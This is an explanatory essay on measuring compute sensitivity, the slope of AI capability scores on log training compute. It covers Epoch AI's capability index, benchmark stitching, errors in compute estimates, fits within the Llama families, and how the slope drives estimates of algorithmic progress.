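# Estimating how AI capability responds to added compute

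## What compute sensitivity measures and why forecasters need it

Compute sensitivity is how much an AI model's measured capability rises when its developer multiplies the training compute by some factor and changes nothing else. Training compute, written F below, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and that its 2023 successor, GPT-4, took 2 × 10²⁵. The practical question is how much better a model would be if its developer trained it with ten times the compute but kept the same methods and the same kind of data.

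The historical record gives no direct answer, since developers hardly ever change one thing at a time. GPT-4 took some 67 times the compute of GPT-3, but OpenAI also had almost three years in between to improve its algorithms and its data. An estimate that credits compute with all of the improvement will promise too much from the next, larger training run. One that credits compute with too little will make research look more productive than it is. (The phrase "compute sensitivity" is not standard, by the way. Papers mostly speak of the slope of capability on log compute, and often write it k.)

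### One equation

"How much better" needs a number. A capability score, C, condenses a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, into a single figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such a score to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On their scale GPT-4 in its version of March 2023 stands at 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. They then related the score to training compute with a straight line:

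C = k ln F + b

The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition, so the equation implies that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, wherever the developer starts. The slope k is the compute sensitivity, which is the rise in C when F grows by a factor of e, about 2.718. Multiplying k by ln 10, about 2.303, gives the rise per tenfold increase, and multiplying it by ln 2, about 0.693, gives the rise per doubling.

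Ho and colleagues' central value for k is 0.168, an average over three families of Meta's Llama language models. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains with the same recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data. At a slope of 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 1.97. To get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by only adding compute to the 2023 recipe, OpenAI would have needed about 500 times GPT-4's compute, or 10²⁸ FLOP.

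The last symbol, b, stands for algorithmic quality, but it covers whatever part of a model's score its training compute does not explain. That includes better network designs, cleaner data and any error in the compute estimate. Algorithmic progress is the improvement over time in what a fixed amount of training compute achieves, which in this equation means a rising b. By convention, the term covers better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI calls it "software progress" in a newsletter essay because much of it may come from data.

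Algorithmic progress also has a second reading, as a saving. Suppose two models reach the same score, an old one with compute F₁ and quality b₁ and a newer one with F₂ and b₂. Setting k ln F₁ + b₁ equal to k ln F₂ + b₂ and rearranging gives

F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k)

This ratio is the efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Ho and colleagues find that b rises by 0.297 a year among frontier models (those that set a new high score when they came out), so their central estimate of the efficiency gain is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or a factor of about 6 a year.

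Effective compute combines the two kinds of improvement by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain since a reference date. Epoch AI's essay explains it with a graph of capability against log compute. Better software shifts the line to the left, and matching the new line's capability with the old software would require multiplying compute by the factor that the shift represents. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using methods from two years after the reference date counts as 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

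Effective compute is a useful concept but somewhat hard to pin down. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute limits in AI regulation, points out that effective compute is only meaningful relative to a chosen measure of performance, and different measures can give different values. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that effective compute doesn't distinguish between innovations that reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities and innovations that make new capabilities possible. GATE still uses the concept as a workable simplification.

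### Splitting a year of progress

Writing the equation for two frontier models a year apart and subtracting one from the other gives an identity for growth:

yearly growth of C = k × (yearly growth of ln F) + yearly growth of b

Training compute for the largest language models grew about 5x a year, with a 90% interval from 3.1x to 7.3x, according to Epoch AI's survey of data to May 2024. Fivefold growth adds ln 5, or 1.61, to ln F each year. Multiplying this by 0.168 gives 0.27 points a year from compute. Algorithmic progress adds 0.30, for a total of 0.57. This is close to the 0.55 points a year that Ho and colleagues measured directly from the scores of frontier models over time, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

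The agreement is worth much less than it seems to be. Ho and colleagues got each model's b by subtracting k ln F from its score, so anyone who adds the two pieces together again gets the score back, and would get it back with any k whatever. The near-match does show that Epoch AI's growth figure for compute roughly suits the models behind the trend in b. On whether 0.168 is the right slope it has no bearing. One can see this by putting in the other slopes from the same paper. Each of the three Llama families gives its own k, and with it its own trend in b:

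| k | Points per tenfold compute | Points a year from compute (at 5x) | Points a year from b | Total | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 4x |
| 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5x |
| 0.168 (average) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 6x |
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 20x |

The total hardly moves, while the efficiency gain in the last column goes from 4 to 20. (The last column holds Ho and colleagues' rounded figures; the rest is arithmetic from their k and b.)

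A low k raises the estimate of algorithmic progress in two ways. If compute explains less of the rise in scores, more of the rise is attributed to b. And if added compute raises scores only slightly, it takes a lot of compute to match a point gained through better algorithms. For scores to rise by 0.55 a year, effective compute has to grow by a factor of exp(0.55 / k), and dividing that by the fivefold growth in actual compute gives the efficiency gain. With k at 0.20 that is 16 divided by 5, or about 3. With k at 0.12 it is 98 divided by 5, or about 20, and at 0.10 it would be close to 50. Because k is a divisor inside an exponential, a modest disagreement about the slope becomes a very large one about the pace of research, which is a good part of why published figures for that pace are so far apart. Ho and colleagues' range runs from 1x to 50x a year. Epoch AI's essay collects estimates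 whose error bars stretch from about 1.1x to 300x, and gives a best guess of 10x with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

Every row of the table fits the same past, so the differences between them don't matter to a forecaster who expects that past to continue unchanged. The rows give different forecasts once one of the inputs changes. Suppose that compute growth slows from 5x a year to 2x because chips, power or money run short. With k at 0.20, yearly growth in the score drops from 0.58 to 0.40, a loss of nearly a third. With k at 0.12, it drops from 0.59 to 0.48, a loss of under a fifth. Suppose instead that compute keeps its pace and AI systems take over enough of the research to double the growth of b. The score then grows by 0.84 points a year with k at 0.20 and by 0.99 with k at 0.12. Ho and colleagues mention that a compute slowdown or automated research could change their trend. In both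 cases, the forecast depends on how much of the past growth came from compute and how much from b, which can't be determined from the trend alone.

These sums treat compute and research as separate inputs, but they are not entirely separate. Laboratories need compute for experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a shortage could slow b as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some innovations give their full benefit only in large training runs, so progress can change k too. The sums for a slowdown are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

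The split also affects how fast a capability spreads. If a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train when it was new and efficiency improves 4x a year, a developer can match it two years later with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, still twice the compute used to train GPT-3. At 20x a year, it would take only 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, which far more organisations can afford. Epoch AI's essay links this to misuse, since novices may be able to train such models themselves soon after the leading models can help a novice with something dangerous. A regulator who writes a fixed compute threshold into law is also making an assumption about the rate of efficiency gains.

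### The argument over "AI and Compute"

A public dispute over how much compute improves AI capability began in 2018, before anyone had a capability score that could settle it. In May of that year, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. It increased by a factor of 300,000 between AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable systems were closer than they had thought.

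In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long spending could sustain the growth in compute used by the largest AI experiments. The price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years for the trend to continue. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, that cost would reach $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, within five or six years. Even with generous allowances for cheaper specialised hardware, he estimated that the trend could last ten years at most.

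That December, Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* raised a more awkward objection, that if people had been underestimating the growth of compute, "we were overestimating the returns on it". Observers had already formed a view of how fast AI was improving, which is the left-hand side of the growth identity. They then learned from OpenAI's post that ln F had been growing faster than they knew. With the left-hand side unchanged, either k or the growth of b has to come down. If Carey was also right that the spending could not last, the natural expectation is a slowdown, from a lower level than enthusiasts had hoped for. Garfinkel noted that people usually interpret fast-growing inputs this way in other fields, such as drug development, where research budgets have soared but output has not.

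*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the formula Capability = Compute × Algorithms. It argued that nobody could observe capability precisely, so the news about compute might be a reason to think that AI systems were better than they looked. It conceded that lowering the estimate of the algorithms was probably the right default. I think the concession was correct, but the formula is poorly suited to the dispute. Garfinkel's claim was about returns to compute, and the formula has no k to represent them, so doubling the compute always doubles the capability.

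Compute growth did slow. Epoch AI estimates in its survey that compute at the frontier grew about 4x a year after 2018, excluding two AlphaGo systems as outliers. Carey was right about spending, but Garfinkel's point about returns remains open because algorithms kept improving over the same period.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured that improvement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, as a fixed target and counted the operations that later networks needed to reach it. The count fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. This figure depends a good deal on the reference point. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the factor would have been 30 if training had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also made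 an early estimate of effective compute, which multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency. They estimated that it grew 7.5-million-fold for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, combining the 300,000-fold growth in compute from "AI and Compute" with a 25-fold gain from algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a faster pace for language models, with the compute needed for a given performance halving roughly every eight months.

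Hernandez and Brown could calculate their factor of 44 without knowing k because they held performance fixed. For the same reason, that factor doesn't show how much better a network would have become if its developer had used the saved compute for a larger training run. Estimating that requires a scale that extends well beyond AlexNet's accuracy and on which a point means the same thing throughout.

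## Choosing a capability scale and a compute figure

The percentage of questions that a model answers correctly works as a capability scale only over a limited range. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against the compute used to train each model. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the format of the questions. Mistral 7B scored 14% in Epoch AI's table of the results, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the rise was about 17 points, with much more scatter.

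Those numbers are out of date. Most of the models are from 2023 and 2024, and Denain already noted that newer ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, did better than older ones trained with the same compute. But the shape of the result is typical of percentage scores. A developer who went from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP would have seen almost no change on GPQA Diamond, even if the larger model was plainly better at easier tasks. Epoch AI lists Claude 2 at 35% in July 2023 and Grok 4 at 87% in July 2025, which leaves room for only one more 12-point gain. Anyone who measured compute sensitivity in percentage points would find a slope near zero, then 12, then near zero again, and those changes in slope would come from the test.

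### Stitching benchmarks together

A longer scale needs tests of different difficulty, joined end to end. In the stitching model of Ho and colleagues, the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that runs from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability and D_b the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores climb as capability passes the difficulty. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models within a narrow band of capability, and one with a shallow slope covers a wider band less sharply.

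The equation comes from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare people who took different tests. It is usually applied to single questions, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question because many developers publish only the average score. One drawback is that a benchmark split into two similar halves would count double in the fit, although the answers would be the same.

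The method doesn't require every model to take every test. The data contain 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. Some models have scores on both an old, easy test and a middling one, and others on both the middling one and a hard one, so the easy and hard tests can be placed on one scale even if no model took both. To make these links more reliable, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and used a standard least-squares routine to adjust them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values.

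The equation doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the capability scale. Only the difference C − D enters it, so adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fix both by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For a test with those settings, the equation gives 50% at C = 0, 73% at C = 1, 88% at C = 2 and 95% at C = 3, so equal steps in capability add less and less to the percentage. On such a test, the 0.39 points of capability gained from ten times the compute would raise a model's score by nearly 10 percentage points at C = 0, but by only 2 at GPT-5's 2.65.

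The fit is decent for such a simple model. The predictions account for 81% of the variation on average among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% among those with more than 25. When Ho and colleagues left out random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the yearly rise at the frontier stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials. The prediction errors mostly reflect specialisation. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on a coding benchmark than its C predicts, and several Claude models do worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because hardly any model had scored well on them yet and most of the scores lay on the flat lower end of the curve.

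The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version of this scale that Epoch AI keeps updated. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Ho and colleagues' paper, GPT-5 is 0.84 above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so one unit of C equals about 24 ECI points, and a k of 0.168 becomes roughly 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. The conversion is approximate because the two fits use different data and somewhat different statistics. It would put GPT-4 at 125, close to the 126.2 that Epoch AI now gives it. In September 2026, the highest score reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* was 166, for GPT-6 Astra.

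The current index improves on the paper in two respects. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that it rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that it also produces a range of plausible scores for each model except the two anchors, which have no uncertainty by construction. These ranges are wide compared with the effect of added compute. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4's range is 120.8 to 130.1, which is about as wide as the gain from ten times the compute. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. With errors this large, a slope drawn through two models would be nearly worthless, and even four or five models don't give a precise estimate.

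*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a similar scale to measure quality for a price index of AI services. It fitted a related model from educational testing, and its scale also has an arbitrary zero and unit. The paper converts each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A perfect score would then imply infinite capability, so the paper changes scores of exactly 0 and 1 to 0.001 and 0.999. This adjustment is harmless, but it shows how little we can learn about the top models from a saturated test.

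### From points to hours

A gain of 0.39 on this scale means nothing to most people. Ho and colleagues therefore related C to the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time that a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. They fitted a straight line from C to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both figures, and kept the rest to check it:

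time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

C accounts for 85% of the variation in the log horizon (R² = 0.85). GPQA Diamond alone accounts for 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data is 62%. The formula puts GPT-4's horizon at just under 4 minutes and GPT-5's at about 3 hours.

Substituting k ln F + b for C turns the straight line into a power law, with the horizon proportional to F raised to the power 3.69k, or 0.62 for k = 0.168. Ten times the compute then multiplies the horizon by about 4.2, and doubling the horizon takes about three times the compute. The slopes of the three Llama families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by between 2.8 and 5.5.

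I would treat the 4.2 as a rough guide. The models behind the mapping differ in their algorithms and data as well as their compute, and some of them are reasoning models. A point of C gained by adding compute to an older training method may not lengthen the tasks a model can finish as much as a point gained by training it to reason. The mapping is also hard to check against the current index because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the index's inputs, so a new fit would partly compare the horizon with itself.

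### Whether the steps are equal

C = k ln F + b makes sense as a straight line only if a unit of C represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Such a scale is called an interval scale, and degrees Celsius are the usual example. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. He compares the ECI to IQ, where the test-makers' statistical assumptions determine the relative size of the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130. Time horizons do have a natural unit, but if capability were proportional to them, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that came before Opus 4.5. He also worries that people design benchmarks around the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress.

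Epoch AI, by contrast, calls its own index (ECI) linear, and holds that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) recounts a dispute in educational testing where some researchers make a similar defence. They hold that log-odds give test scores a real unit, because a statement about how much one student's odds of a right answer exceed another's has a definite meaning. The stitching model fits this idea fairly well, because on any one benchmark each further unit of C adds the same amount to the log-odds at every level.

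But it does so because Ho and colleagues chose a sigmoid, and the scores give little reason to prefer one. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which each further unit of C adds the same number of percentage points between those limits. Its R² was 0.868, against 0.864 for the sigmoid. *Artificiality's First Exam* reports a more general argument from the other side in the testing dispute, that one can stretch or squeeze a hidden trait in any way that keeps the students in the same order and get an equally valid model. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for an explicit theory of capability in AI testing, likewise stresses that the assumed equation defines ability in these models, and that this ability differs from observed accuracy.

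In practice, the choice of curve may not matter much. Reasonable curves produce similar pictures, and Lewis considers the choice a fairly minor issue for the broad trend. He objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. One could check which trends remain after refitting the index with other curves, or with only the benchmarks that already existed when a model came out. The good straight-line fit between C and log time horizon is also some evidence for C, since METR builds its measure in a different way. The fit supports pairing C with the logarithm of the horizon, but it doesn't show whether the horizon or its logarithm is closer to capability itself.

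I think Lewis is right about the intervals, but much of what forecasters want from k doesn't depend on them. At k = 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to C for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the rival scale, time horizon, the same increase takes GPT-4 from about 4 minutes to 16 and GPT-5 from about 180 to 750, so the gain in minutes grows with capability even though the gain in C is constant. But two models that tie on one scale also tie on the other, so the ratio of their training compute is the same on both. The split between gains from compute and gains from algorithms also stays the same, at least over short periods, because near any given level of capability a change of scale multiplies both gains by the same factor.

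| Conclusion | With a new zero or unit | With any change that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models is more capable | Survives | Survives |
| Compute saved at a fixed capability | Survives | Survives |
| Share of progress due to compute | Survives | Survives over short periods |
| Numerical value of k | Changes with the unit | Changes, and may vary along the scale |
| Whether each tenfold increase adds the same amount | Survives | Fails |
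| Whether progress is speeding up | Survives | Fails |

The second row needs some care because Ho and colleagues' main estimate of the efficiency gain, exp(0.297 / 0.168), may mix two units. It takes k from the Llama families and the growth of b from frontier models, which sit higher on the scale, where a unit may mean something different. They also tried a direct method that avoids this problem. Its estimate is the safest from Lewis's objection but also the noisiest. They sorted models into capability bands 0.3 units wide and tracked how much less compute later models in each band needed. The median reduction was about 10x a year, but individual bands ranged from 2x to 400x. This spread is not surprising, because at k = 0.168 the difference between the bottom and top of a band corresponds to a factor of 6 in compute.

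### Counting the operations

Compute seems easier than capability to put on a consistent scale because it is a count of operations, but the total can be hard to find out. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, describes two main methods for estimating the total when developers don't publish it.

One way to estimate training compute from hardware is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image generator ImageGPT, took about 2,500 days to train on a V100 chip. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

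The other method counts arithmetic operations. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, a neural network does about two operations per parameter (a number set by training), a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the inputs, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation.

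Even for a well-documented model, the two methods can disagree. Counting gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 3-70B and the hardware method gives 9.8 × 10²⁴, so Epoch AI records a middle value of 7.9 × 10²⁴. Its figure for the smaller Llama 3-8B, 7.2 × 10²³, matches the count alone. The larger model used just under 9 times the compute of the smaller one by counting, but 11 times according to Epoch AI's figures. If the counts are right, a slope through the two recorded points is about 9% too low. It is therefore better to use one method for every model in a family when estimating k.

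Training compute is much harder to estimate for closed models, because companies don't publish the figures that the two methods need (parameters and tokens for one, chips and running time for the other). In Epoch AI's table, the compute column is blank for every Claude model, and the entry for GPT-4o reads "Not known". Some of the estimates that do exist rest on little evidence. The one for Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, starts from a press report that training cost less than 20 million euros and divides this by a rental price of 1.90 euros per chip-hour. The one for Zhipu's GLM-4 depends on somebody's speculation that the model has 200 billion parameters.

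Most of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 come from companies that disclose little, so there is seldom a usable estimate of their training compute. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5, which Ho and colleagues say used about a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, a model released a month earlier with similar performance. Reasoning models have made the compute figure harder to define and to find, because more of the compute now goes into work outside the main training run.

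The gaps are also systematic. The models with good compute figures are mostly those with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If this tuning helps models of all sizes equally, it raises b and doesn't change k. If it helps small models more, the estimate of k will be too low.

An analyst can estimate a model's unknown compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve of scores against compute fitted to models whose compute is known. Epoch AI does this for some models and warns users to exclude them from any analysis that relates benchmarks to compute. An estimate made this way always puts the model on the fitted curve. If the model scores highly because of better algorithms, the method overestimates its compute, and including it in the analysis would seem to confirm a slope that the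 analyst had already assumed.

### How errors in compute flatten the slope

Random errors in the capability score C make the slope k less certain, but on average they don't bias it. Random errors in ln F flatten the fitted line, which makes k too small. This is because the models that seem to have used the most compute tend to be ones whose compute was overestimated, so their capability is lower than that much compute would really produce. The reverse happens at the low end.

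The size of the effect follows from the formula for a least-squares slope, the covariance of C and the measured ln F divided by the variance of the measured ln F. Suppose that the true values of ln F have a standard deviation of s and the errors, independent of the true values, one of e. The errors add nothing to the covariance, but they raise the variance from s² to s² + e². Hence

measured k = true k × s² / (s² + e²)

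With a true spread of 1.5 and an error of 0.5, the fraction is 2.25 / 2.5, or 0.9, so the measured k shrinks by a tenth. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4, 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, implies an error of about 0.5. Because k is inside an exponential, even this reduction changes the implied efficiency gain considerably. If the true slope is 0.168 and the measured slope is 0.151, the implied gain goes from about 5x a year to nearly 8x, on the earlier assumptions that scores rise by 0.55 a year and compute grows fivefold.

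Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they may be. If every model in a sample had the same grade, and the true spread were again 1.5, a true k of 0.168 would come out as follows (the last two columns are arithmetic from the 90% bands):

| Grade | 90% band | Standard error in ln F | Measured k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x | 0.67 | 0.140 |
| Likely | within 10x | 1.40 | 0.090 |
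| Speculative | within 31x | 2.09 | 0.057 |

In principle, one can correct for this by dividing the measured k by s² / (s² + e²). The correction is small for good estimates, but for speculative ones it triples the result based on a guess about the size of one's own errors, so it seems better to leave those models out.

The table is also something of a worst case. A shared error, such as a utilisation figure that is 20% too high for every model, shifts the whole line sideways and changes only b. The formula also assumes that each recorded figure is the true value plus noise. An analyst with little information will often record a typical value for a model of that size and date, so the true values scatter around the recorded one, and errors of that kind don't flatten the line. Real estimates probably mix the two kinds of error. The flattening should be weakest where a developer has published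 parameters and token counts for several models that differ widely in size, as Meta did with Llama.

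## Estimating the slope within one model family

Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion parameters to 65 billion. The largest took about 14 times the training compute of the smallest. All four share one network design and much the same training data, so better algorithms can't explain why the largest scores highest. A slope fitted to these four models therefore excludes the effect of algorithmic progress, which a slope fitted to models from different developers and years would include.

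Comparing models within one family is the closest public data comes to the experiment of multiplying compute and changing nothing else, and the developer has already paid to train the models. The main drawback is that a family usually has only three to five models.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted such lines to many families. They wanted to predict how language models do on complex tasks without paying to train models of many sizes, so they took 77 open models from 21 families and collected their scores on eight benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted averages that capture most of the differences between models. The first such average explained nearly 80% of the variation. It gives some weight to all eight benchmarks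 and works as a general capability score, S. Within each family, S rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f log F + ν_f

The subscript f marks the family, so each family has its own slope θ and starting level ν. This is the equation C = k ln F + b, except that k can differ between families. Ruan and colleagues interpret θ as how efficiently a family turns compute into capability.

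The lines fit well, with an R² above 0.9 within families, but R² is a weak test with so few models. If three models are equally spaced in log compute and the second increase in score is only a third of the first, a straight line still has an R² of 0.92.

The slopes differed widely. Ten times the compute added 0.13 to the score in Meta's OPT family, 0.38 in LLaMA, 0.52 in Llama 2 and 0.58 in CodeLlama, which Meta trained for programming. Some of this spread probably comes from the scoring scale. S is an average of percentage scores, which barely change while a model does little better than guessing, and the families with slopes below 0.2 are mostly older models that score low at every size. The stitched scale of Ho and colleagues should have less of this problem, and their slopes are closer together.

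Ruan and colleagues also used the equation in reverse to calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match any given model. This amounts to effective compute with Llama 2 as the reference recipe. The calculation needs only benchmark scores, so it works even for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that observational scaling laws predict performance better than laws based on compute or parameter counts. But observational laws predict from a model's scores on other benchmarks, so their success doesn't show that the slopes on compute are right.

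### From one slope to a rate of progress

Ho and colleagues use families for a narrower purpose. They need one value of k, which they then apply to all models to separate compute from algorithmic quality. The procedure has two steps, each with two parts:

1. Within each family, fit a straight line to C against ln F. Its slope is that family's k. Average the slopes, weighting each family by its number of models.
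2. With that k, calculate b = C − k ln F for every model whose training compute is known. Then fit a straight line to b against release date, using only models that were at the frontier of capability when they came out.

The slope of the second line is the yearly rise in b, written Δb, and exp(Δb / k) is the yearly efficiency gain.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 illustrate the second step. Their capability scores are 1.60 and 2.65, and Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it grades the second figure as speculative. At k = 0.168, the threefold increase in compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 3.14, or 0.19 points. That leaves 0.86 points for b over 2.4 years, or 0.36 a year. The line Ho and colleagues fitted to the frontier models rises a little more slowly, by 0.297 a year.

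Each of their three Llama families has four models. The fourth column below is recomputed from the two before it.

| Family | k | Δb per year (95% interval) | exp(Δb / k) | Published efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5.3 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 3.7 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 28 | 20x (7x to 50x) |
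| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 5.9 | 6x (1x to 50x) |

The recomputed 28 differs from the published 20 because the inputs are rounded. If k is between 0.115 and 0.125 and Δb is between 0.395 and 0.405, the result is between about 24 and 34, and 24 rounds to 20 at one significant digit.

Using LLaMA's slope instead of Llama 2's lowers k by only a tenth but raises the recomputed gain from 3.7x to 5.3x. Using Llama 3.1's slope raises the gain another fivefold. If Δb stayed at 0.297, a k of 0.12 would give a gain of 12x. The rest of the increase comes from the higher Δb.

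The intervals in the table are too narrow because they leave out error in k. Ho and colleagues derived each one from the scatter of b around its trend over time, holding k at the family's fitted value. The overall range of 1x to 50x runs from the lowest limit in the three rows to the highest, so it reflects disagreement between families but not the uncertainty in the slope within each one.

Two choices in the procedure have a smaller effect. The first is which models count as the frontier. A model trained with little compute but an excellent recipe can have the highest b at the time without being the most capable. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b instead of the highest C, the central estimate rose from 6x to 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

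The other choice concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Part of the compute behind a distilled model went into its teacher and doesn't appear in F, so the main analysis leaves such models out. Keeping them adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15. The average k then falls to 0.1625, and the central efficiency gain is about 5x a year. Qwen's slope alone gives 8x, with an interval from 4x to 20x. Qwen falls within the Llama range, which is somewhat reassuring because it comes from another developer. The exclusion is imperfect, since laboratories often don't say how they trained a model. Ho and colleagues think that even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

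### Eleven models

The three Llama families have only eleven distinct sizes, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in three. Epoch AI lists the largest Llama 3.1 model twice, as a base model and as a version tuned to follow instructions, which may be where a count of four comes from. Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives a compute figure and an ECI score for all eleven sizes, so anyone can refit the slopes.

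LLaMA's four models lie almost exactly on a line that rises by 12.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope for Llama 2 is 12.8, but with much more scatter, and its 34-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 13-billion one. The slope for Llama 3.1 is 9.1. The paper's slopes, converted at 24 ECI points to one unit of C, are about 10, 11 and 7. The current index therefore makes all three families look more sensitive to compute than the original scale did. A likely reason is that the index now counts random guessing as zero, which spreads out scores at the bottom of the scale, where most of these models are.

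A straight line has two free parameters, so a fit to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating its error. For Llama 2, the standard 95% interval around the slope is so wide that it includes zero. The interval for Llama 3.1, which has three points, is even wider.

One remedy is to assume that all families share one slope and differ only in their starting levels. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. Their model uses the same coefficients on model size and training data for every family, and a family's starting level represents how efficiently it converts inputs into ability. They criticise Ruan and colleagues for giving every combination of family and benchmark its own coefficient, which they say leads to a poor fit and weak predictions.

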